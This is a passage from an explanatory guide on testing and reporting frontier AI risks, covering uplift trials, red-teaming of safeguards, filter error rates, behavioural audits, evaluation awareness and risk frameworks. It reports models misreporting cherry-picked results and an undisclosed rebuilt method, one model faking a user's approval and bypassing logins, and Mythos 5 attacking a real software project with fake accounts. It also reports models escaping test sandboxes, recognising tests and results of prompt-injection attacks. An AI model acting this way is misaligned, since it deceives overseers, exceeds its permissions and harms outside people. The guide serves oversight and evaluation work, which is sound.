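An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If each try has a 4.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 1 − (1 − 0.049)^20, or about 63%.

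| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still allowed | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 95% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit, so a reader can easily check a report by hand. A developer will often need far more than 60 attempts to argue from inability, meaning that Heron couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards.

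The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the real task. If 60 attempts consist of ten tries at each of six problems, they provide less evidence about a seventh problem than 60 different problems would. More attempts also do not correct for weak elicitation, because the limit applies only to the setup that the testers used. The calculation could also overstate the risk, because an attacker has to recognise a success. Each try in a laboratory may also take weeks, so 20 tries may be unrealistic.

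Trials that compare two groups have a similar problem. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI completed the core sequence 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if AI at least tripled the completion rate, to about 20%.

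Many trials are much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier ones with 8, 10 and 30 participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer, Reflection, had 20 novices write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the report acknowledges the small sample and an outlier. But it still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

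The trial can't support that conclusion. All 20 people in the analysis had an AI model, so the comparison could at most show whether Beam was more helpful than Kimi K3. If both models had made the novices ten times better at planning, the two groups would still have looked the same. Comparing a new model with one that people can already use is a reasonable way to measure the risk added by releasing the new one, but with ten people in each group the result is very uncertain.

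### Testing whether AI can do AI research

Some developers also test whether a model could speed up the development of more powerful models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, which told GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

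On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods over equal running times and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure fell to 15%, and even that part seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models claimed more than this. They had rerun almost identical training runs and kept the best results, which Fable 5 described in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and Sol's left them out. Keeping the best of several runs raises the reported score even when the method is useless. If scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

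Taking the best of several attempts is fine when estimating what an attacker who can retry might get, as in the elicitation example above, but misleading when comparing the result with a method that had only one try. A developer that lets a model run or write up its own evaluation should have a person check the raw results.

Newer models then came out that had probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". The task no longer measures invention for such models. They still didn't fully match the original result, which suggests that carrying out a research idea is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one. Epoch AI has so far tested models on only one research problem, so the 15% figure isn't a general measure of how much AI research a model can do.

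### Writing the report

Most scores need a range as well as a single figure. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for the number of runs and for both the average and the highest score, because one dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones.

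The conclusion should follow from the results in a way that a reader can check. For this, STREAM has several criteria that few readers would think to look for:

- what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release;
- any notable disagreement about what the results meant;
- what the developer expects its models to be able to do in the near future.

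The second is particularly useful. If staff got the final results the day before the launch, the tests probably had little influence on the decision.

ISED adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. Reports should also state how the testers contained the model. CSIS describes how models escaped their test environment during OpenAI's July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

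Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as test questions about weapons or working methods for getting round safeguards. STREAM lets a developer leave these out without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes that developers publish the main findings and limitations but share fully specified threat models only with trusted parties. Public readers may therefore not get enough detail about a threat to judge whether the tasks represent it well. ISED gives another reason to withhold test questions: if they get into the training data of later models, those models' scores will mean little.

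### The EU's standards for evaluators

The state laws don't set standards for how testers work. The EU's Code of Practice does, for the companies that have signed it. Kodama and Chen summarise what its evaluation teams should have, as appropriate for the risk:

- **Access to the model.** This may include its internal activity, the raw scores it gives to possible next words, its written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards, so far as security allows.
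- **Information.** This may include the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, its training data and earlier test results.
- **Time.** The Code recommends at least 20 business days with the model before release.
- **Resources.** Evaluators need enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and give them adequate access, information, time and resources too.

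A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This saves effort on minor updates, but it relies heavily on the comparison between the two models. If the developer elicited the new model's capabilities poorly, the model could look no more capable than its predecessor and avoid the outside test that might have caught the mistake. Anyone reviewing a claim to the exemption should check that both models had equally good test setups.

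Twenty business days, or about four weeks, is long enough to run many benchmarks and try different setups, but the laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, after more than a year of work by a team of four. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR therefore suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year, separately from any one release, and using them to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, far less than training a leading model, and METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

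METR's proposal makes sense only if a developer can respond to bad news after release. Heron's developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. If it planned to publish the weights, it would have a much stronger reason to wait for the trial, because it couldn't take them back.

Outside evaluators are more useful to the public if they can publish their results themselves. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk before release, has published reports independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. It follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and additional principles of its own meant to keep its assessments independent and transparent.

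### What a regulator learns

A regulator can use capability tests as an early warning, especially if the developer repeats the same measurement over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

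These are OpenAI's estimates on its own tasks, so a regulator couldn't safely compare them with another company's. But the trend is informative even if the exact level is doubtful. It is also compatible with the poor results in Epoch AI's test, because a model can do many of the separate tasks in a research project and still fail at the whole. OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track and report such indicators publicly.

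Capability results also show which safeguards a model needs, because developers' frameworks tie extra safeguards to capability thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for biology and chemistry. Astra was also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for speeding up AI development. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests.

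Translating a test result into an amount of risk is hard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This prediction is about a hypothetical result, but it gives regulators some idea of how large an effect would be alarming. It also suggests that risk may rise much less than novices' success rate, perhaps because attackers also face obstacles outside the laboratory.

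METR points out that filters against chemical and biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build. If a developer starts work on them only when a trial shows that its model is dangerous, it will have to delay the release or go ahead without properly testing them. So as Heron's scores approach a threshold, the regulator should ask what the developer will do if the next model crosses it, and whether those protections are ready.

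## Running and reporting safety tests

If capability tests show that a model could help someone cause serious harm, the developer has to find out whether the model's safeguards would stop that person and whether the model behaves as intended when nobody is attacking it. In safeguard tests, testers act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. In behavioural tests, they give the model a task and check whether it does anything it shouldn't, such as exceeding its permissions or lying about its work.

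A model that resists attackers well can still behave badly on its own. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, told Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm. But nobody had tricked the model into it, so testers who measured only its resistance to attackers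 could have missed the problem.

### Stating what the safeguards must achieve

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve and list the safeguards they plan to use. They should then gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify relying on the safeguards.

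Developers can start from their usage policy when they write the requirements. If the policy forbids people to use Heron to make weapons, the matching requirement is that the safeguards prevent that use. UK AISI also wants developers to name the threat actors and state their assumptions. For Heron, the requirement might be that someone with an undergraduate science degree and $15,000, using the public product, can't get material help in producing a dangerous virus.

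No tester can confirm an absolute requirement like that, so the developer also needs a numerical version. For example, it could require that no tester with that background correctly answers more than five of 50 set questions within 100 hours. People may still disagree about the numbers, but the disagreement will be specific.

The list of safeguards should include measures to stop the system from giving harmful help, to keep dangerous people from using it, and to keep both kinds of safeguard working over time. UK AISI's principles don't cover protecting the model's weights from theft, which needs separate tests.

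The requirements also determine what counts as a successful attack. Deciding this is especially hard in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits; low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find; and benign uses, such as debugging. The filters on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, are designed to block all prohibited and high-risk requests, and they also block many low-risk ones as a safety margin.

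Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has looser rules on finding flaws in source code, so an answer that counted as a bypass in June might be allowed in September. Anyone comparing the number of successful attacks on two models should first check whether the developer changed the rules in between.

### Recruiting attackers and measuring their effort

UK AISI recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports three sets of outside attacks on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards:

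| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four with help from a second AI model |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

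The results would mean very little without the middle column. Seventy-four hours is about two weeks' work for one person, and a criminal group could spend far longer. The results are good evidence that the safeguards would delay a small team. Anthropic describes getting past them as extremely difficult but not impossible. Raconteur reports a much larger exercise, which it credits to UK AISI, in which attackers made 1.8 million attempts on 22 older models and got past the safeguards of every one.

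I would question the condition "from Fable 5.1 alone", because real attackers can use two models as easily as one. Anthropic replies that it expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. It may be right, but testers could check this by giving the weaker model the same tasks by itself, which would show how much Fable 5.1 had added.

A report should also describe the attackers' skill, what they knew about the safeguards, and what feedback they got. Anthropic's automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model, is told when the filter blocks it, and can go back to an earlier point to try something else. These conditions are probably easier than real ones, since a real user who behaved like that might lose their account.

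The attacker's strength can even change which model looks safest. Gray Swan tests coding agents for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a file or a web page. It ran two versions of its automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models had no special protection against prompt injection:

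| Model (with extended reasoning) | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |

Opus 5 looked over three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but much worse against the stronger one. On a fixed collection of known attacks, Fable 5.1 looked nearly immune, since an attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success.

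The stronger attacker had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, so its success rates are well above what a real attacker could expect. But a fixed collection of attacks gives success rates that are too low, because real attackers adapt. A developer that published only the 1.0% figure would therefore mislead readers.

A test result reported under one model's name can depend on another model. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as cyber-related, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack went through the older model, although Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. The 56.9% therefore describes the product customers use and is little evidence about the new model.

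### Rating, fixing and retesting

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, which it is developing with partners, for rating the severity of successful attacks on cyber safeguards. The rating depends on how far the attack takes someone beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily they could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could learn about it. The total score gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Staff may raise the calculated level but not lower it. If the attack adds nothing to what existing tools can do, the level is 0 regardless of its other scores.

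A drawback of that last rule is that the same attack on the same model gets a lower rating as other companies' models improve, because those models count as existing tools. The attack can still do as much damage as before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) deals with a similar problem by considering two levels of risk: what the company adds to the risk from other developers, and what the total would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A severity scale could do the same.

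A case from June 2026 shows how fixing and retesting can work. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what it did next:

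- It gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same software flaws, and every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an exploit in the report.
- It trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones.

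The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Comparing the model with weaker ones was the right check, and it suggests that the bypass added little risk. The 99% figure is less informative, because it covers only the technique that Anthropic trained the filter to stop. A better retest would also have new attackers try variations of that technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged more harmless coding requests, but didn't publish how many more.

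Retests also have to use the same version of the test as the results they are compared with. When Anthropic changed the tasks for its automated attacker, it ran the new version on three earlier models and Fable 5.1. Without those extra runs, nobody could have known whether a change in the score came from the model or the test.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose Heron receives a million requests, of which ten are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

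- Harmful requests caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 on average
- Harmless requests flagged: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

A report on a filter has to give both the share of harmful requests it blocks, here 95%, and the share of harmless requests it blocks by mistake, here 0.5%. If the developer reported only the first rate, readers wouldn't know about the 5,000 false alarms, or that only about one blocked request in 527 is harmful. Each rate is also easy to perfect on its own, since a filter that blocked every request would catch all the harmful ones and a filter that blocked nothing would have no false alarms.

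It should also estimate how common harmful requests are, because the same filter performs very differently when they are less rare:

| Harmful requests per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 4,950 | 66% |

Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people affected. If an older model answers them instead, the harm is small. If the company closes their accounts, nearly everyone it punishes will be innocent. If staff spend five minutes reviewing each flagged request, they will need over 400 hours per million requests.

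A second check can remove most false alarms. In Anthropic's cyber safeguards, a check that takes little compute screens all traffic, and a separate AI model examines whatever it flags. If Heron's second check kept 95% of the harmful requests and only 2% of the false alarms, about 9 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones would remain, so roughly one in 12 flagged requests would be harmful. However, the system would now miss about one harmful request in ten.

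Developers also accept this tradeoff in real products. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered by about 5% of a user's ordinary requests, ten times the rate in the example. Mowshowitz thought this was reasonable because the practical alternative was no access to the model.

Anthropic publishes how often Fable 5.1 itself, before any filters, avoids giving harmful help and how often it refuses benign requests. Without the instructions that Anthropic's chat product adds, the model avoided giving harmful help on 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. With those instructions, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%. The instructions cut harmful answers by a factor of about 11 but added a few unnecessary refusals. The benign requests all touch on sensitive subjects, so the 0.34% doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

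A developer needs red-teaming results as well as the two rates, because none of these figures measures what a determined attacker could do. The 95% in the example is an average over a fixed set of harmful requests, but an attacker will keep rewording a request until it falls in the other 5%.

### Auditing how a model behaves

In a behavioural audit, testers put a model in many invented situations and score what it does. Much of the work is automated. One AI model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the environment, and another grades the transcript. The auditor may rewind a conversation and try a different approach, so a report should state whether bad behaviour counts on any branch of the conversation or only on the last one.

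Average scores from these audits can hide the cases that matter most. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, according to hugobowne's notes on its system card in *Automated Behavioral Audit*. A model could get this average by scoring 1 or 2 nearly every time, or by scoring 1 in 96% of cases and 10 in the other 4%, which would be much more worrying. Developers should publish the spread of scores and describe the worst cases.

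Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's audit. But the most informative numbers in its system card come from other kinds of checks.

Anthropic monitors how its own staff use the model. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model worked around a restriction to finish its task. In one case, it needed the user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. At that rate, a company that generated ten million responses could have up to 1,000 such cases.

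In another test, the model had to use a program that required a login, but it had no password. It tried to guess one in every run, as did every other Claude model Anthropic tested. In about 20% of runs, it did something more serious to get past the login.

The two rates probably differ so much because ordinary work seldom puts the model in that position. A report should therefore give both the rate in ordinary use and the rate when the opportunity arises. The second rate better predicts what would happen if customers began using the model for a new kind of work.

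Anthropic traced the password guessing partly to training exercises that had accidentally rewarded it. About half of its computer-use exercises encouraged cheating or made it possible. The company removed these exercises from later training runs, but that doesn't change the models it had already trained.

Audits can also miss problems. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its internal tests, caught the recent incidents. One partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials, and a search of older records then showed that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic's audit has little coverage of very long tasks or of several agents working together. After the incidents in cybersecurity tests, the company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

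Tools that detect bad behaviour make mistakes. In a study of cheating by models, UK AISI adjusted its detector to reduce false alarms, then tested it on known examples of cheating to see how many it missed. It reported the results as lower bounds, which is a sensible default for any audit that relies on automatic graders.

As an unusual check on its report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal discussions and asked it whether the draft assessment of Mythos 5.1 was fair. The published reply described the draft as accurate but listed omissions, including two observations by outside partners that Anthropic said it couldn't describe without a third party's permission. A model from the same company is not an independent reviewer, but without its reply readers would not have known that those observations existed.

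### When models recognise a test

The main doubt about behavioural tests is that a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Other published figures are lower, but they measure different things. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites tests by the evaluator Apollo Research in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly stated that it was being evaluated in 58% of scenarios, compared with 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic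 found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 96% and the 43% are compatible, since a model can consider a possibility without acting on it.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes a certain test, while a badly behaved model that can't recognise tests passes 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is well behaved by five. Now suppose the badly behaved model recognises 96% of tests and always passes those. Its overall pass rate is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 96.8%, so a pass raises the odds that the model is well behaved by only about 3%.

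Running many tests could make the method work. Over 100 independent tests, that model would have about a 96% chance of failing at least once. But this requires the tests it doesn't recognise to be representative of the rest, and they may be mostly the harmless ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts overall, but more often in the scenarios that matter most, such as those about resisting shutdown.

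The example also assumes that the model is willing and able to hide its faults. Redwood Research argues that if models often know about an audit and can conceal misalignment strategically, evaluators shouldn't expect to catch them. The 96% figure supports the claim that models often know about an audit, but not that they can strategically conceal misalignment.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They recreated UK AISI's July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.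 The original incident also supports the recommendation, because Mythos 5 made the same excuse there while attacking real people.

A model may behave better or worse than usual when it suspects it is being tested. Cheema complains that Anthropic measures how often Mythos 5.2 suspects this but barely estimates how the suspicion affects its behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount a good test result.

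Tests of filters suffer less from this problem, because a filter is a separate system that only has to spot harmful content, and testers can see whether attackers got dangerous help. Tests of the model's own refusals are more open to doubt, since the model might refuse more often when it suspects that the person asking is a tester.

Researchers have proposed several replies:

- **Suppress the suspicion.** Anthropic tried to identify and suppress Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, then checked how it behaved, as Americans for Responsible Innovation describes. This measures the effect directly, though the suppression may be incomplete or change other things about the model.
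- **Test the ability to hide.** Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model could evade an audit if it tried. A clean audit means more for a model that is bad at this. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing secret side tasks unnoticed, which weakens the reassurance from its own audit.
- **Look inside.** Apollo Research (2026) argues for giving evaluators deeper access to models' internal workings. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, from a policy think tank, recommends keeping models' written reasoning readable, because much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading it.
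- **Watch real use.** The Institute for Security and Technology wants to rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and a good response to incidents.

Live monitoring seems the most promising of these for harms that a company can notice and reverse, but it is poorly suited to harms that would be catastrophic even if they happened only once. It also depends on monitors being able to catch the model misbehaving. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

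### Publishing results without publishing attacks

A developer can publish many details of a successful attack without helping anyone repeat it. Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs tests gives the hours, the number of requests and the number of breaks. The company also publishes detailed lists of what its cyber filters should and shouldn't block. These lists give attackers little they couldn't learn by trying, and outsiders need them to judge whether the filters are meant to block the right things.

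| Usually safe to publish | Better to withhold |
|---|---|
| Number and severity of successful attacks | The prompts and the order in which the attacker used them |
| Hours, requests and skill needed | Software that automates the attack |
| The general area of harm | The harmful answers themselves |
| Whether weaker models could do the same | Exact filter settings and known blind spots |
| Time taken to fix the problem, and the result of the retest | Any detail that would lead others to an unfixed weakness |

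Facts published together can be riskier than any one of them alone. If a report states that only one safeguard failed, names the subject and mentions that no fix exists, a skilled reader will know where to attack. Developers can wait to publish some details until the problem is fixed.

Testers who keep their methods secret should still report specific results. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but readers can't compare that phrase with anything. CAISI could have published how long its testers worked and how often they succeeded without revealing the methods they used.

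### Checking promised protections

Regulators can use safety tests to check whether the protections described in a company's published documents exist and work. A regulator first needs to establish which customers get those protections. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 94% of the time in Anthropic's chat product, but only 60% of the time when tested through the developer interface without added instructions. A company could truthfully promise the higher rate for its own product while many people used the model through other companies' apps. Safeguards against biological weapons could have the same gap.

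The regulator should also confirm that testers used the settings they reported. Gray Swan found that some runs listed as "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier system cards had used extended reasoning. Gray Swan corrected the mistake itself, but a regulator who relied on the earlier cards would have had wrong numbers. Test logs would let an inspector check the settings directly.

The developer should set thresholds for safety tests before running them, as with capability tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks what cybersecurity results would have changed Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2, and finds no clear answer. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses an example safety case to show one way to connect test results to a developer's decisions.

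Government testers can also attack the safeguards, as CAISI did in June. Anthropic has since promised government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. But tests before release can't show whether the safeguards stay in place, since a company may loosen a filter after complaints about false alarms. If Heron's developer promised that its filter would catch 95% of harmful requests, a regulator could send the live product a new set of test requests every few months, from ordinary accounts and without warning. If the catch rate fell sharply, the regulator would have reason to ask what had changed.

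## Writing a risk management framework and reporting against it

The developer's risk management framework should state what the developer will do if Heron's filter starts catching fewer harmful requests, because a regulator that finds such a decline needs to know what the developer promised to do about it.

### The risk management cycle

A framework describes a cycle that the company repeats for every frontier model. For Heron and biological weapons, the steps might be:

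1. Identify the risks. Staff list the ways Heron could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus.
2. Model how the harm would come about. They break that route into stages and estimate how hard each one is with and without Heron.
3. Set thresholds. They decide how capable Heron must be before it needs stronger protections, and how well those protections must work.
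4. Measure what Heron can do.
5. Apply the safeguards and test them.
6. Decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.
7. Repeat the process when the model, the safeguards or the likely attackers change.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) takes much of this from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then pairs each capability threshold with a level of effectiveness that the safeguards must reach if the model reaches that threshold. The company must use its risk model to show that each pair keeps the risk within the tolerance.

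With invented numbers, suppose that 20 people a year try to use Heron to make a virus for an attack. Of these, 5% get past the safeguards, 1% of those who do succeed in making the virus because of Heron's help, and 10% of those who make it go on to kill more than 50 people:

20 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 attacks a year

That is one attack per thousand years. If the developer will accept at most one per 10,000 years, it needs to reduce the risk a further tenfold, which it could do by cutting the share of people who beat the safeguards from 5% to 0.5%. If the next model raised the success rate in the laboratory from 1% to 5%, that share would have to fall again, to 0.1%.

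Nobody knows how many people would try, so the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The calculation is still worth doing, because it turns "acceptable risk" into a target, and testers can check whether the safeguards meet it. A company that never states its tolerance accepts whatever risk its safeguards happen to leave. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had stated a tolerance as a probability and a severity.

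### What the laws and the EU Code require

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The California Legislature lists ten topics for it to cover, which fit the cycle roughly like this:

| Step | Topics the framework must cover |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds and measure | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk; use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards |
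| Apply safeguards | Mitigations that follow from the assessments; cybersecurity for unreleased model weights |
| Decide | Review of the assessments and safeguards before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company |
| Repeat | Updates to the framework, including how the company decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report; identifying and responding to critical safety incidents |
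| Run the whole process | Use of national and international standards and industry best practice; internal governance; managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight |

Two risk management steps are largely missing. The required topics don't include looking for new kinds of risk, because the act lists the kinds of catastrophe that count. The company must describe how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but it doesn't have to state how much residual risk it considers acceptable.

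New York requires a framework to cover the same topics as California does, but in more detail. California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out. A page of general principles might satisfy California's wording, but it would be hard to defend as the detailed account New York requires. A developer that wants a single framework for both states should write it to New York's standard.

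According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's law required a "safety and security protocol" that detailed the company's testing procedures and designated senior staff responsible for compliance. The amended law replaced that protocol with California's framework.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to specifying "systemic risk acceptance criteria", judging the model against them, and using the result to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using it, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Companies must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, calls these four risks non-negotiable.

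CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, which the company defines in advance in terms of the model's capabilities. The company chooses its own tolerance but can't change it when a release is imminent. Suppose Heron's developer had decided to accept at most a doubling of novices' success rate, and the trial showed that Heron multiplied it by 2.5. The developer would have to improve the safeguards or hold the model back, and couldn't raise its limit to a tripling in launch week. A company can still choose a very generous tolerance at the start, but outsiders who see the figure can then object before the company has a product to defend.

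### Clauses that an outsider could find broken

Many companies write frameworks that nobody could catch them breaking. These are invented examples for Heron:

| Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|
| We will test our models regularly. | We will complete all our biology tests before each release and at least every six months. |
| We will strengthen safeguards if the model provides meaningful uplift. | If novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as those without it, we will not release it until outside testers have spent 500 hours failing to beat the filter. |
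| Leadership may consider a pause. | The chief risk officer must approve each release in writing and must refuse if a required test is missing. |

An outsider would still need evidence, such as dated test results, to check the clauses on the right, but would at least know what to ask for.

Anthropic's first framework had a clause like this, which required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that it had completed the latest round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The delay did little harm, and Anthropic argued that the extra time had produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months. That may have been sensible, but it means the first recorded breach of a precise clause led the company to loosen it.

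A framework can also be too precise. If it names a particular test, staff may have to keep running that test long after models have saturated it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping tests specified in advance. A better approach is to specify the decision, the deadline and the person responsible, and let staff replace the tests as long as they publish what they changed.

Companies can avoid exceeding their own capability thresholds by leaving the numbers out of their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds and that its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cybersecurity. The final version, published in August 2025, omitted the specific thresholds.

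### How Anthropic's policy changed

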